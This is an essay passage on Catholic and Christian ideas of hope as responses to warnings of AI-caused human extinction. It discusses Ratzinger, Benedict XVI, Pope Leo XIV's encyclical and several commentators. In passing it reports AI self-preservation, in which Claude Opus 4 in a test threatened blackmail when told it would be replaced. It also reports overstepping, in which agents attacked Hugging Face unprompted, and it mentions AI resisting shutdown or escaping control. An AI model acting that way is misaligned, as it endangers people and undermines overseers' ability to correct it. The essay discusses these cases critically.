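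Ratzinger's example is Psalm 73. The psalmist has kept God's law all his life but is sick, while cynics who ignore God are healthy and admired. His circumstances don't improve, but when he goes to the sanctuary to pray, he finds that being near God is enough. Ratzinger sees the same idea in John's Gospel, where Jesus says that whoever believes in God already has eternal life.

For Ratzinger, the real difference between eschatology and utopia is therefore that eternity can overlap with the present and the future cannot. For a long time, he says, people heard that eternal life was unreal and that a better society was a real goal they could give all their strength to. But the better society never arrives for the people who work for it, because it always belongs to some unknown later generation. He compares them to Tantalus, who in Greek myth stands in water up to his neck with fruit hanging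 in front of his mouth. The water sinks when he bends to drink, and the fruit moves away when he reaches for it.

The comparison suits a perfect society, which each generation has to put off because it finds its own society imperfect, but not ordinary improvements. Many of the doctors who set out to eradicate smallpox in the 1960s lived to see it gone. Future generations also arrive, and everyone alive today belongs to one that people in 1900 could only imagine. Humanity's survival is more like the end of smallpox than a perfect society, because people who prevent a catastrophe this year will be alive next year to enjoy the result.

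Ratzinger's second argument in *On Hope* (1985) is against Ernst Bloch, who thought that human beings could produce the future they hoped for. Ratzinger replies that people need hope because nothing they can do fully satisfies them. A child hopes for a holiday or a good school report, and such hopes give life its colour, but behind them is the hope of being loved in a way that death cannot end. He tells of a professor who told a newly confirmed boy that he should be grateful to his parents for his life. The boy answered that he would much rather not be alive. Ratzinger thinks people despair in this way when nobody has made them feel welcome in the world.

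Ratzinger also disagrees with Pieper, who thought that any anticipation of the good contradicts hope. Ratzinger thinks hope needs a foretaste of the good, which faith supplies. He cites the Letter to the Hebrews, which calls faith the "substance" of things hoped for and praises Christians who cheerfully accepted the loss of their property because they had a better possession. His model is Francis of Assisi, who gave up rank and wealth.

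### Keeping the kingdom of God out of politics

Ratzinger took the "kingdom of God" to mean God's rule, which is already present wherever people love God, and not a future state of society. He therefore held that no government or revolution could bring it about, and he objected to political theologies that look for the kingdom in political change, above all liberation theology. His objection is weaker against Moltmann, a political theologian who also denied that people could build the kingdom themselves.

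Rowland (2024), in *Faith, Politics and Eschatology in the Thought of Joseph Ratzinger*, places Ratzinger in the tradition of Augustine. On her account, he credits Christianity with destroying the myth of the divine state and leaving politics to reason, which for him includes morality. In a 1977 essay, published in Polish as *Eschatologia i utopia* (2018), he defends reason against two errors. Some believers expect political measures to bring about the messiah's kingdom, and others expect the problems of history to solve themselves at the end of time. A Christian who leaves the risk from AI to God makes the second error.

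Ratzinger thinks that mixing politics and faith harms both. Politicians who promise salvation cannot deliver it. According to Wygnanski, a church that promises a better society becomes one more of the many groups offering earthly optimism. Utopias are still useful, because people can judge existing institutions against an ideal of justice without predicting that anyone will reach it. On this view, Christians have to argue about AI licensing and inspections on the same grounds as everybody else.

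### *Spe salvi* on progress and perseverance

In *Spe Salvi*, an encyclical (a letter of papal teaching) on hope, Benedict XVI (2007) explains how he thinks Europeans came to put their hope in progress. In the seventeenth century, Francis Bacon expected science and invention to restore the mastery over nature that humanity had lost in Eden. People had previously looked to Christ for that restoration, and faith now became a private matter. The French revolutionaries and then Karl Marx moved the hope from science to politics. Benedict argues that Marx explained how to overthrow the old order but not how to run the new one, because he forgot that people remain free to do evil. Benedict quotes the philosopher Theodor Adorno's remark that progress runs from the sling to the atom bomb, and says that science can destroy mankind unless forces outside science steer it.

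His main argument is that goodness doesn't accumulate the way knowledge does. An engineer starts from what earlier engineers discovered, but each generation has to choose the good for itself and can reject everything its parents learned. So although he considers good institutions necessary, he thinks none can guarantee a good society for ever, and one that could would have abolished freedom.

Extinction is an exception to this picture of each generation beginning afresh, because a generation that destroyed humanity would leave nobody to begin again. Even if each generation had only a 1% chance of destroying humanity, the chance of surviving a hundred generations would be about 37%. This seems like a reason to want institutions that bind later generations, at least on this point. Benedict need not object, because laws against murder also limit what people can do, and nobody thinks they abolish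 freedom.

Benedict may underrate institutions. His first example of hope is Josephine Bakhita, whom slave traders kidnapped in Darfur at nine and sold five times. In Italy she learned of a master above all masters who loved her, and when her owners wanted to take her back to Sudan, she refused. Hope may have given her the courage to refuse, but she also needed the law, and Benedict does not mention that an Italian court upheld her freedom in 1889.

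Benedict then distinguishes the great hope, which is God, from the greater and lesser hopes that keep people going day to day, such as love, success at work or the end of a crisis. People need these hopes, but when one comes true they find it was not everything they wanted. A better world cannot be the great hope either, because it keeps receding. On this view, the survival of humanity would be a lesser hope than God, although a very large one. Benedict still says that Christians must always be committed to improving the world.

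Benedict argues that people who work for the world's future will either tire or become fanatics unless they also have a hope that failure cannot destroy. One of his examples is Augustine, who had planned a quiet life of contemplation until the bishop of Hippo in North Africa pressed him into becoming a priest. He spent the rest of his life preaching, settling quarrels and helping the poor. Roman Africa was under threat throughout those years and fell at the end of his life, but Benedict does not think Augustine wasted his time. He says that doing good makes sense "even if outwardly we achieve nothing".

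This could help Daniel, who gave up because he thought he could make no difference. But Benedict overstates his case when he says that *only* the great hope can give people the courage to persevere. De La Torre perseveres without expecting to win, and plenty of unbelievers have resisted tyrannies for decades. A hope beyond history also doesn't reliably prevent fanaticism, as religious wars show.

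Benedict calls Christian hope an active hope, in which people struggle to keep the world from moving towards a "perverse end". He takes the phrase from a 1794 essay by Kant, who imagined that Christianity might cease to be worthy of love and that the Antichrist would then rule for a time through fear and self-interest. Kant was describing a moral collapse that people would live through, so reading the sentence as a call to prevent extinction extends its meaning, though not unreasonably, given what Benedict says about science.

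Benedict also says that "a hope that does not concern me personally is not a real hope". This raises the same problem Pieper had with the dying woman who hopes that her grandchildren will grow up. Benedict has a better answer than Pieper, because he says that nobody lives or is saved alone, and that Christian hope is always hope for others. Her grandchildren's lives therefore do concern her, though it is much less obvious that the lives of strangers in the year 3000 do.

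### Wygnanski and the people of the year 3000

Wygnanski, who has a background in electronic engineering, was working on a doctorate in theology at Durham University when he wrote *Motivation from Joseph Ratzinger's Eschatological Realism for Protecting Humanity's Future* (2024), an article in the Dominican journal *New Blackfriars*. It begins with the first test of an atomic bomb in July 1945, which he treats as the start of humanity's power to destroy itself. He then adds the risks of engineered pandemics, climate change and AI that does not share human goals. He cites a Forecasting Research Institute study that puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the chance of extinction at 6%.

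Wygnanski takes much of his account of the stakes from longtermists, philosophers who regard improving the far future as a key moral priority. One of them, Toby Ord, points out that the earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion years, long enough for trillions of people to live. Wygnanski thinks people can see that avoiding catastrophe is prudent without accepting all of longtermism. He asks why people who agree do so little about it.

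He works through four kinds of motive, which he takes from the psychologist Daniel Batson, and finds that each weakens over long stretches of time:

- **Egoism** gives people little reason to act, because future generations can do almost nothing for them.
- **Altruism** usually depends on sympathy, which is hard to feel for people who may never exist.
- **Loyalty to a group** fades as the group grows, so family and country win out over humanity in the year 3000.
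- **Principle** falters because philosophers cannot agree on what the living owe to the unborn. Utilitarian sums become unmanageable when the future may be almost infinite, and it is unclear how people who do not exist can have rights. Kant was troubled that earlier generations work on a building in which only later ones will live.

The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher calls this the "motivational problem". Love and solidarity normally grow between people who meet, and nobody can meet the unborn.

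Wygnanski uses Ratzinger's idea of eternity to connect the present with the distant future. The prospect of a better world far in the future does not make that connection by itself, and he admits that it would make very little difference to him if a galaxy full of happy people never came about. Ratzinger argued in a 1969 radio address that people cannot live without a future, and that neither science nor collective progress can give them a sufficient one. Eternity, unlike a distant future, can enter the present. A believer who prays for God's kingdom to come is asking for it today as well as at the end of time. God's eternity also includes all of history, so by turning towards God she also turns towards the people of the year 3000.

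The final step uses Paul's image of the church as the body of Christ. Ratzinger thinks of human beings as a single organism with a shared destiny, even after death. He asks how anyone could reach final peace while others still suffer because of what she did. In a passage from his book *Eschatology*, quoted in Commonweal, he says that eternal life does not isolate a person, and that people gain access to eternity in the communion of saints. Wygnanski concludes that future people belong to this body as much as the living do. A believer can love them without knowing them or expecting any thanks, and her hope can overcome the indifference most people show toward existential risk.

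Ratzinger wrote in 1982 that technology which reaches further into the future brings a greater responsibility for the rights of coming generations, so Wygnanski does not claim to have discovered a new duty. He has in mind Paul's complaint about his own failure to do the good he wants to do. Wygnanski expects his argument to strengthen the existing ethical case and to keep believers from forgetting about future people when they decide what to do.

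### Does it move anyone?

Wygnanski's claim is about motivation, so evidence about what people do could support it or count against it, but he offers none. Most of the people he credits with drawing attention to existential risk, from Bertrand Russell to Ord, argued from secular premises, and he says that a general Christian response remains underdeveloped. Perhaps most Christians have never considered the question. If so, membership in the body of Christ does not make future people vivid to them without a good deal of help. A researcher could compare believers and unbelievers who give the same estimate of the risk, and see which group gives more time or money to reducing it.

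In an earlier article, Wygnanski observes that Catholics are good at feeling close to people in the distant past, and asks why they can't feel as close to people in the distant future. One reason is that the saints have names and stories. Catholics can ask Francis of Assisi to pray for them, but they know nothing about any particular person in the year 3000.

The argument also has the same gap as Williams's appeal to love for particular people, because the body of Christ can include only people who exist at some time. Ruth's bond with people in the year 3000 is a reason not to leave them a poisoned earth, but not a reason to make sure anyone is alive then. Ratzinger's work suggests a way to fill the gap, because he says each person takes her final place only when the whole organism is complete. If God would let human beings cut history short before then, they would deprive everyone in the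 body of something, including Ruth.

Like Tanner's view, Ratzinger's may make preventing extinction seem less urgent, because he says in the Prague lecture that nothing good is ever lost. And if eternity is equally close to every generation, its closeness gives Ruth no special reason to act in this decade. She needs a forecast for that, along with love for the people in danger.

Ratzinger's hope is more useful when acting requires sacrifice. An engineer may believe that her company is endangering everyone and still keep quiet, because she would lose her salary and a large shareholding if she spoke up. Benedict writes that people need the great hope most when they have to put the truth before their career and possessions. He contrasts the patience of the Christians in Hebrews with shrinking back from a dangerous truth. A person who does not regard her wealth as the foundation of her life can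 bear to lose it. Unbelievers can have this freedom too, but here it is at least clear how the hope would lead to action.

Wygnanski also wrote about a longer timescale than that of the September 2026 warnings. If Coxon is right that AI could kill everyone before the end of the decade, most of the victims are already alive. Egoism and ordinary affection should then be enough to move people, because they and their children are in danger. Clare can't blame her inaction on the remoteness of the year 3000 if her friends would die too.

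### The freedom of the species to fail

Around the beginning of November 2022, Wygnanski shared the earlier article, *Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future*, on the Effective Altruism Forum in a post titled *A Theologian's Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk*. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them worry about extinction. When he shared the article, the question of whether God would let humanity destroy itself came up directly.

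Wygnanski argues there that believers must trust in God while knowing that people can now end their own history. He asks whether they have any grounds to assume that Christ would return to prevent this, and calls the belief that humanity will last until its appointed end a presumption. He draws on the theologian Christopher Hays and his colleagues, who hold that the date of the end is not yet fixed and depends partly on what people do. Some early Christians thought so too, and Tertullian says that they prayed for the end to be delayed. Wygnanski does not take this to mean that the end of time would rescue humanity if it fails. In his view, God hopes that people will mature enough to handle their power, but they may not.

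A commenter who had grown up Catholic and left the church replied that Christians cannot believe this. According to the creeds, Christ will come to judge the living and the dead. Paul writes of those who will still be alive on that day, and Jesus promises that the gates of Hades will not prevail against his church. The commenter concluded that humanity cannot die out before Christ returns.

Wygnanski answered by comparing humanity with the individual. Christians already believe that a person can fail to live as God hopes, despite God's providence, and people of deep faith still look both ways before crossing the road. He admitted that theologians had much left to work out, but did not think the problem was fatal to Christianity.

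The commenter did not accept the comparison because Scripture says that some individuals will be lost, so theologians have to explain how that is possible, but it does not say that humanity may die out before Christ returns. It seems to say the opposite, since God has declared, not merely hoped, that Christ will judge the living.

The former Catholic has the better case on the texts. Wygnanski also weakens his position when he wonders whether God's promise to Abraham of descendants as numerous as the stars might be literally true. An Anglo-Catholic commenter enthusiastically took up the idea, calculated about 300 billion trillion descendants and inferred an intergalactic empire. If God has guaranteed that empire, humanity is not free to fail before it is built.

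A believer who accepts the commenter's argument can rule out human extinction before Christ's return, but she can't rule out that AI will kill nearly everyone she knows. For Christ to judge the living, somebody has to be alive, but the creed does not specify how many. A catastrophe that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 people. Christ might also return just as the last survivors were dying.

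Working to survive would not be pointless even if survival were guaranteed. Another commenter, who was not quite a Christian, observed that he had been certain he would finish his comment but still had to write it. In a better example, from the Acts of the Apostles, an angel tells Paul during a storm at sea that everyone on his ship will live. When the sailors try to slip away in the lifeboat, Paul warns the soldiers that they will not survive unless the sailors stay on board.

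## The Vatican on AI and hope, 2025 to 2026

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on AI, Pope Leo XIV asks for both trust and work, much as Paul trusted the angel's promise and still made sure that the sailors stayed on the ship. Leo signed the encyclical on 15 May 2026 and presented it ten days later. It followed the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a doctrinal note from the last months of Pope Francis's life on how artificial intelligence differs from human intelligence.

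### Weapons and existential risk

The note's best-known warning about humanity's survival is in its discussion of war. Christian Today's *Vatican sees dangers in AI* (2025) quotes the passage, which says that weapons operating without direct human intervention pose an "existential risk" and that this danger "demands serious attention". The Vatican links the danger to an older worry about technologies that give armies uncontrollable power to kill civilians.

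The Vatican released the note the day after International Holocaust Remembrance Day. *Morality of AI depends on human choices, Vatican says in new document*, a report from the US bishops' conference, quotes the note's description of AI as "an extension of human power". Nobody can predict what AI will be able to do, but past atrocities are reason enough to worry about how people will abuse it.

That is a good argument about misuse, since people who have massacred their neighbours with simple tools would presumably do more harm with better ones. It is less helpful on loss of control, because there is no historical example of a tool evading the people in charge of it.

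The Vatican does consider loss of control elsewhere in the note. In paragraph 45, it observes that AI systems sometimes follow paths that humans cannot reconstruct, and that people's ability to keep them serving human purposes "may effectively diminish" as the systems get better at learning independently. In paragraph 9, it mentions superintelligence, an AI that surpasses human intellectual capacities, and reports that some people fear such possibilities, even if hypothetical, could "eclipse the human person".

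In much of the note, the Vatican argues that AI can perform tasks but cannot think, by which it means that a machine has no body, conscience or openness to truth and goodness. Such a machine could still be very dangerous. A chess program can beat a grandmaster without understanding anything in the Vatican's sense, and an AI could resist shutdown without understanding what it was doing.

Paragraph 45 also contains the more doubtful claim that AI systems ultimately pursue the goals humans have assigned to them. If that were always true, keeping AI safe would mostly mean assigning it good goals. But alignment researchers worry that training may produce goals nobody intended, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to.

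### Two remarks about progress and change

Two remarks in *Antiqua et Nova* bear on the difference between hope and optimism, though hope is not its main subject. Paragraph 97 takes up Francis's criticism of the "myth of progress", the belief that new technology will solve ecological problems without any ethical reflection or deep change. An AI company that counts on its next model to fix the dangers of the present one comes close to the same belief, unless it also has people planning what to do if the next model fails to fix them.

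The other remark concerns social scoring, in which a government or company rates people using data about their behaviour. Quoting Francis, the Vatican objects in paragraph 94 that algorithms must not exclude "the hope that people are able to change". A social score is a kind of forecast, which may be accurate for most people with a certain record and still be a bad reason to deny one of them a chance to do better.

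The people who build AI could also change course, even if their record may justify a gloomy forecast. A campaigner has to believe this to bother writing to them. It would still be foolish to leave them unsupervised in the meantime, just as a parole board can hope that a prisoner has changed and still require him to report to an officer every week.

### Neither naive enthusiasm nor unfounded fear

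Leo XIV chose the date of his encyclical to mark 135 years since *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's response to the poverty of industrial workers. In his launch address, printed in the Vatican's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he says that AI is bringing a transformation of similar size, perhaps with even greater consequences.

In paragraph 14 of the encyclical, Leo rejects both naive enthusiasm and unfounded fear. This leaves open whether the extinction warnings are well founded. A Catholic has to look at the evidence about AI to find out, and Leo told his audience that the Church does not possess technical answers.

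In the address Leo says more simply, "Let's not fear artificial intelligence". Hans Jonas, who thought people had a duty to let distant dangers frighten them, would have objected. But Leo also asks his listeners to stay awake, quoting Paul's advice to the Thessalonians not to sleep as others do. A few verses before that advice, Paul warns that destruction will come suddenly, while people are talking of peace and security. Two verses after it, he tells his readers to put on the hope of salvation as a helmet. Paul evidently did not think that hope would make anyone less watchful. His warning applies to people like Clare, who treats a 99% chance of survival as a certainty.

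In the address, Leo demands that people "disarm" AI, by which he means freeing it from the logics that make it an instrument of "domination, exclusion and death". He had heard troubling accounts of weapons that are almost impossible to govern, and of algorithms that use prejudiced data to deny people healthcare or a job. He compares the task to the Church's long campaign for nuclear disarmament. He adds that AI, like nuclear energy, should serve everyone, so he isn't asking for its abolition.

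The address does not mention human extinction, and the only loss of control it describes is over weapons. Leo's idea of disarmament fits those concerns, since it is about people using AI to dominate others. An AI that escaped its makers' control could be deadly even if they had meant well. Disarmament in Leo's sense might still reduce that risk indirectly. Companies and governments take chances with safety partly to get ahead of one another, and they would have less reason to do so if they stopped treating AI as a means to power.

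The encyclical's most practical proposal for anyone worried about extinction is Leo's call for a slower pace and for politics that can slow things down (paragraphs 106 and 107). He published it two months before the AI companies' employees asked for tools to pace development, and nearly four months before Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly. Ruth could quote the Pope in her next letter to her member of parliament, but she would still need experts to explain how a slowdown could work and how one country could check that another was keeping to it.

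### A present that is not fixed

Leo gives people two reasons for hope in successive paragraphs. In paragraph 210 he says that the present is not a fixed fate. This claim about history contradicts both campaigners who have decided that doom is inevitable and executives who say that nobody can stop the technology. It supports the belief that a good outcome is possible, which the standard account of hope requires, but not the belief that one is likely.

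Paragraph 211 discusses theological hope, for times when suffering seems to have the last word. Like the great hope Benedict XVI describes in *Spe Salvi*, this hope would remain even if it were really too late to prevent an AI catastrophe and paragraph 210 no longer helped.

Leo then warns against resignation disguised as realism (paragraph 212) and recommends a healthy realism (paragraph 218). The two can be hard to tell apart because a resigned person and a realistic one may give the same forecast. Hubinger's forecast is grim, yet he works on alignment, while Daniel cites his own forecast to explain why he has stopped reading about the subject. A good way to detect resignation is to ask what news would make the person start trying again, because if no news would, the forecast isn't why they stopped.

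In paragraph 213, between these two, Leo quotes the Catholic novelist J. R. R. Tolkien on doing one's part. The thought should help people who feel they must either save the world or give up. Ruth is not responsible for every AI company, and she can write her letters without knowing whether they will be enough.

Doing one's part could also become an excuse. An engineer might decide that her part is to write good code, and that someone else should decide whether to build the system. If everyone at the company reasons like this, nobody is looking after the outcome. The Vatican had already pointed out in *Antiqua et Nova* that it can be hard to establish who is responsible when a complex AI system does harm, and it wants ultimate responsibility to rest with human decision-makers at every stage. For the head of an AI company, or a government minister who could regulate it, doing one's part has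 to include considering the combined effect of everyone else's work.

### Building, and a song

After calling for disarmament, Leo told his audience that people must also build. He recalled the 2017 floods in northern Peru, where he had worked as a missionary. Mud had buried whole houses, and he said rebuilding meant repairing people's bonds and restoring their trust as well as replacing what the water had destroyed. His biblical model is Nehemiah, who found Jerusalem's walls in ruins and persuaded its discouraged inhabitants to rebuild them.

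These examples of recovery suit the harms that AI may do to work, trust and public life. Like Moltmann's memories of 1945, they are less suited to extinction, because people could not recover from it and would have to prevent it.

Leo calls what he wants to build the "civilization of love", a phrase he takes from Paul VI and John Paul II. In the Vatican's text of the address, he says it is "not a naïve dream" but "a direction", and the path that Christ opens within history. People can walk in a direction without predicting when or whether they will arrive. This helps with Ratzinger's complaint that a better society always recedes from those who work for it, because a person who has repaired one neighbour's house has already done something worthwhile. Leo does sound more hopeful about history than Ratzinger usually did. He asks God to let the civilization of love mature within history, though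 this request is part of a blessing and not a prediction.

The encyclical's title echoes the Magnificat, Mary's song in Luke's Gospel, which Leo discusses in paragraph 243. Mary sings that God has brought down the powerful from their thrones and filled the hungry with good things. Leo points out that nothing around her has changed, with Herod still king and the hungry still unfed.

An optimist in Mary's position would have had little evidence that things would improve, but in Luke's story an angel has promised Mary a son, and she is already pregnant when she sings. Her song contradicts the political situation, as Moltmann thought statements of hope must, but it rests on a promise that God has begun to keep. Christians today can trust the same promise. The song is about what God does for the lowly and to the proud, and it doesn't promise that humanity will get through the next ten years. Christians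 have received no message like the angel's saying that it will.

### Will anything human be lost?

Leo comes closest to a guarantee in paragraph 233, where he says that nothing authentically human will be lost. A frightened reader could easily take this to mean that AI will not be allowed to destroy humanity.

The sentence cannot be a promise about history, because then it would already be false. Whole peoples have died out, along with their languages and songs, and countless parents and children who loved one another have died. All of that was authentically human, and it has been lost from history. If the sentence is true, it must be because God keeps or restores what is lost.

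This is also what Catholics would expect it to mean. In *Gaudium et Spes* (1965), the Second Vatican Council taught that people will find the good fruits of their work again, cleansed and transfigured, when Christ hands over his kingdom to the Father. The council also taught, in the same paragraph, that nobody knows when the earth and humanity will reach their end.

The word "authentically" implies that some things will not last. Leo's address hints at how to understand this by quoting Paul's advice that each builder should take care how he builds. Paul goes on to say that fire will test the work, and that if it burns up, the builder will suffer the loss, though God will still save him. An AI company built out of vanity might be the kind of work that burns, while an engineer's refusal to hide a danger might last.

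Leo's sentence thus expresses ultimate hope, and it is compatible with human extinction just as belief in the resurrection is compatible with death. Like Wygnanski's appeal to the body of Christ, it does not apply to people who never come to exist.

### Acting as if

In a July 2026 reading of the encyclical, Craig Thompson takes hope to mean acting as if a better future were possible. This fits the paragraph on doing one's part, and it is practical for someone like Daniel because he can go to a meeting with Ruth without first talking himself into feeling more cheerful. He may find there that more is possible than he thought.

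But Leo goes further than "as if." A chess player who knows she has no chance of a draw can still play on as if she might get one, out of politeness to her opponent, without hoping for it. In paragraph 210 Leo says that the present *is* not fixed, so he thinks that people who work for a better future are right about the world and not merely behaving well. In paragraph 211 he also gives them a reason to hope that does not depend on their own actions.

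Thompson's version describes what a hopeful person does, and an unbeliever could adopt it unchanged. Like Havel's account, it gives people a way to keep working but nothing to hope for if the work fails.

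## Christian replies to AI extinction warnings, 2023 to 2026

When Leo XIV joined the discussion in 2026, Christian academics, ministers and campaigners had been replying to the extinction warnings since 2023. More replied that autumn. Some doubt the forecast because of what they think machines can do, and others because they believe God governs history. Still others accept that a catastrophe could happen but remain hopeful.

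### Replies before September 2026

Margaret Hu, a law professor, wrote *Hope in the Age of AI* for the University of Notre Dame, a Catholic institution. She accepts the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 warning that AI could cause human extinction, and asks how people can keep hoping. She answers that they should look honestly at the danger, imagine a better future and work towards it through laws, institutions and technical safeguards. This, she writes, is how "we enact hope". Her model is the US Constitution, which James Madison and his colleagues designed by drawing on history, philosophy and science. She wants lawyers and engineers to work together in the same way.

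The founders, however, could learn from the faults of the Articles of Confederation, the failed constitution they were replacing. Nobody would survive extinction to correct the mistakes that caused it. Most of Hu's examples concern disinformation and cyberattacks, and she concedes that interdisciplinary research may sound like an insufficient response to the end of humanity.

Braden Molhoek and Peters wrote *Hopes and Hazards of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) for the Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences in Berkeley, California. By "hopes" they mean hopes within history, such as better medicine. They compare experts who say the future depends on people's choices to the prophets of ancient Israel. The clearest biblical example is Jonah, who announced that Nineveh would fall in forty days. The city repented and God spared it. If AI warnings work the same way, a grim forecast is a reason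 to act.

Molhoek and Peters think a moratorium on AI research is unlikely. They also doubt that keeping AI under human control would be enough. Because they believe in sin, they worry that the person in control may be malicious, and an AI that did what that person wanted would then be dangerous. They suggest that congregations ask members who work with AI to explain it to everyone else. This modest proposal is useful because a church can't assess a forecast that none of its members understand.

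Alex Fry (2024), in *Moltmann, the Common Good, and AI*, writes about the "existential threat" of AI but doesn't mean extinction. He means the anxiety people feel when AI deepens inequality, companies track them online and work loses its meaning. He thinks that policies are necessary but leave this anxiety in place, so people also need to make sense of what is happening to them. He finds three resources in Moltmann:

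- *God in Creation* traces how modern people divided knowledge into narrow specialisms in order to dominate nature, and Fry sees AI as a late result.
- *Theology of Hope* requires salvation to reach people in their present suffering.
- *The Crucified God* presents a God who is in relationship with the whole creation.

Fry offers this only as a starting point, and it would need much more work to apply to extinction. Someone who feels like a cog at work may recover a sense of connection with God and other people, but this won't help her judge whether an AI could escape its makers. Moltmann's writing on nuclear war is closer to the problem of extinction, but Fry doesn't use it.

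### Askonas and the cathedral

Jon Askonas of the Catholic University of America gives the fullest discussion of hope and optimism in these replies. His essay *Building a future in the face of the apocalypse*, published in Comment in autumn 2024, uses Pieper to explain modern dread. He says a society frightened of its future needs hope rather than optimism, which he calls "the piling up of facts on the bright side". He describes hope as a virtue that people practise by acting for the good even when the evidence is against them.

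Askonas takes two parables from Matthew's Gospel as models. The wise bridesmaids bring spare oil because they are sure the bridegroom is coming, and the faithful servants put their master's money to work because they expect him back. The others are unsure and put things off. Askonas also cites the example of Louis IX of France, who oversaw the consecration of Chartres Cathedral in 1260, the year for which Joachim of Fiore had predicted the end of the age.

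But Joachim was wrong, so nobody lost anything by carrying on. The cathedral is a good example of calm during a false alarm, though people can't learn from it how to respond to a real danger.

Askonas also argues that if humanity's fate depends on what people do, they can't help despairing, because nothing they do is ever enough. But his own list of modern doomsdays includes two counterexamples, the destruction of the ozone layer and Y2K (the fear that computers would fail at the turn of the millennium). In both cases people believed that the outcome depended on them, and they acted. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and programmers corrected the software.

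Askonas has a better argument about means. He argues that people who think the end of history is at stake may decide that anything is allowed, so Christians should resist "extraordinary means" of making the future safe. This is a good reason to be wary of giving any world authority unlimited power over technology, but a weak reason to oppose inspections of AI companies, since airlines and nuclear power stations have had inspectors for decades. Askonas never says which safety measures he would not count as "AI safetyism".

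In *Pope Leo and the AI apocalypses*, Nathan Schneider (2026) reads Leo's encyclical as a similar attempt to counter the secular visions of apocalypse that have spread among people who work on AI.

In WORLD's *Building hope in the age of AI*, published in September 2025, Washington policy consultant Nathan Leamer quotes the claim in Askonas's essay that God is the author of history and infers that AI is also an opportunity for the church. His best example is a congregation in Virginia that uses AI to translate its services into nearly 20 languages. This is a good reason to like translation software whether or not God is the author of history, but it has no bearing on extinction. Leamer moves from hope in God to optimism about a technology, although Askonas had tried to keep hope and optimism separate.

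Alec Hill, a former president of the student ministry InterVarsity, wrote *AI Peril #6* in August 2026, a month before Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He describes a quarrel between "boomers", who expect AI to bring utopia, and "doomers", who expect disaster. He asks the boomers what sinful human beings could align an AI *to*. He also reports that a group of experts estimated a 12% chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100.

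He then says that Christians have a different story, in which the Messiah returns, judges humanity and renews the planet. A person could believe this story and also accept the doomers' forecast, because the forecast is about the coming decades and Hill is talking about the end of all things. His account of Christ's return gives no reason to think the 12% is too high, and his question about alignment suggests that it might be too low.

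### Doubts about what machines can do

When Hubinger's estimate made headlines in September, Evangelicals Now asked several Christian scientists and ministers about it. Gavin Merrifield, general secretary of Christians in Science, was cynical about AI companies that start urging caution just as their investments and share prices look shaky. He added that people outside the companies had been urging caution for years. This weakens his first point, because those people had no shares to protect.

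John Wyatt, a research scientist, thought talk of extinction "seems overblown". He does expect AI agents to be capable of catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially when wicked people control them. But the attack on Hugging Face showed that wicked users are not the only danger. David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and Methodist minister, blamed hype from companies that want money for a utopia and from politicians and journalists who fear Armageddon. He advised only caution, which is sensible whether or not extinction is likely.

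The most detailed technical argument came from David Watts, a biophysicist. He says the belief that superintelligence is inevitable is a myth that depends on a materialist worldview. He argues that machines could completely replace humanity only through robots, which need electricity, whereas people lived without it for millennia. If superintelligent robots did appear, he thinks they would probably split into factions and destroy one another.

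Watts is right that nobody has shown superintelligence to be inevitable, but it could be dangerous without being inevitable, and a machine would not need an immaterial mind to do harm. His point about electricity is more interesting, because AI systems need it and people can survive without it. But someone would have to cut the power, and a system that resists shutdown would presumably protect its supply. About a billion people were alive in 1800, before anyone had electric power. Today's eight billion depend on it for much of their water, food and medicine. Watts has given a reason to think some people would survive a long blackout, but most might not.

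He also leaves out biological attacks. An engineered virus doesn't need robots to spread it or electricity after its release. The warring factions would also be fighting where people live.

### God's government of history

In *AI will not have the final word over humanity* (The Christian Post, 2026), Joseph Mattera argues from the Bible that the world belongs to God, so no company, government or machine has the moral authority to decide whether humanity should continue to exist. He cites the Tower of Babel, whose builders God stopped when their project went too far, and Matthew 24, where Jesus says that God will cut short the days of tribulation because otherwise nobody would survive. Mattera therefore holds that the biblical future "does not conclude with humanity being exterminated by its machines" but culminates in Christ.

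Mattera's claim about authority is true but doesn't help, since murderers kill without having the authority to. He also cites Noah's flood as proof of God's rule over the world, although in that story God's rule is compatible with the death of everyone except one family. He allows that people can cause "enormous devastation" but says they cannot overthrow God's purposes. A Christian can accept this careful statement whatever they believe about AI.

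In *Is AI the end of the world?*, Dan Wells argues that this world will end, but that the end is "just not going to come through the medium of AI." He wrote this for CARE, a British Christian charity, some time after Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4 in 2025. He takes the dangers seriously, describing rogue AI, badly specified goals and new bioweapons. He then turns to the New Testament, where Christ sits far above every power, and to the promise of a new heaven and a new earth.

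Wells traces the dangers of AI to human sin rather than to a rogue computer. Yet he earlier describes a test in which testers told Claude Opus 4 that it would be replaced, and it threatened to expose an engineer's fictional affair. People built the model and set up the test, but in Wells's account nobody told it to blackmail anyone.

The New Testament scholar N. T. Wright discussed the same fears on a podcast, according to The Christian Post's *NT Wright warns of AI dangers* (1 December 2026). A listener in Washington, D.C., had written that superintelligence was one of the things making the future feel dark, and asked whether she misunderstood the Bible's promises or had too little faith. Wright recalled how frightened people were of nuclear war in the 1950s and pointed out that the great powers had agreed to prevent it. He said that humans have a God-given responsibility for the world,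 which they should not hand over to machines. He also said that God limits the damage sinful people can do, and cited 1 Corinthians 15.

The nuclear comparison supports Wright's call for responsibility better than it supports calm, because governments had to negotiate and people had to protest. In 1 Corinthians 15, which Wright cites for the limit, Paul argues for the resurrection of the dead. If the limit is that God will undo death, any number of people could still die first. Wright needs to cite a different text if he means that God will stop a catastrophe before it kills everyone.

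### From Christ's last word to a forecast

When a minister at a Christian funeral says that death does not have the last word, she means that God will raise the dead, not that the person in the coffin is still alive. The promise would mean the same thing if that person were the last human being.

"Christ has the last word" doesn't imply that extinction will not happen, because it is a claim about how everything finally turns out, not about what happens before then.

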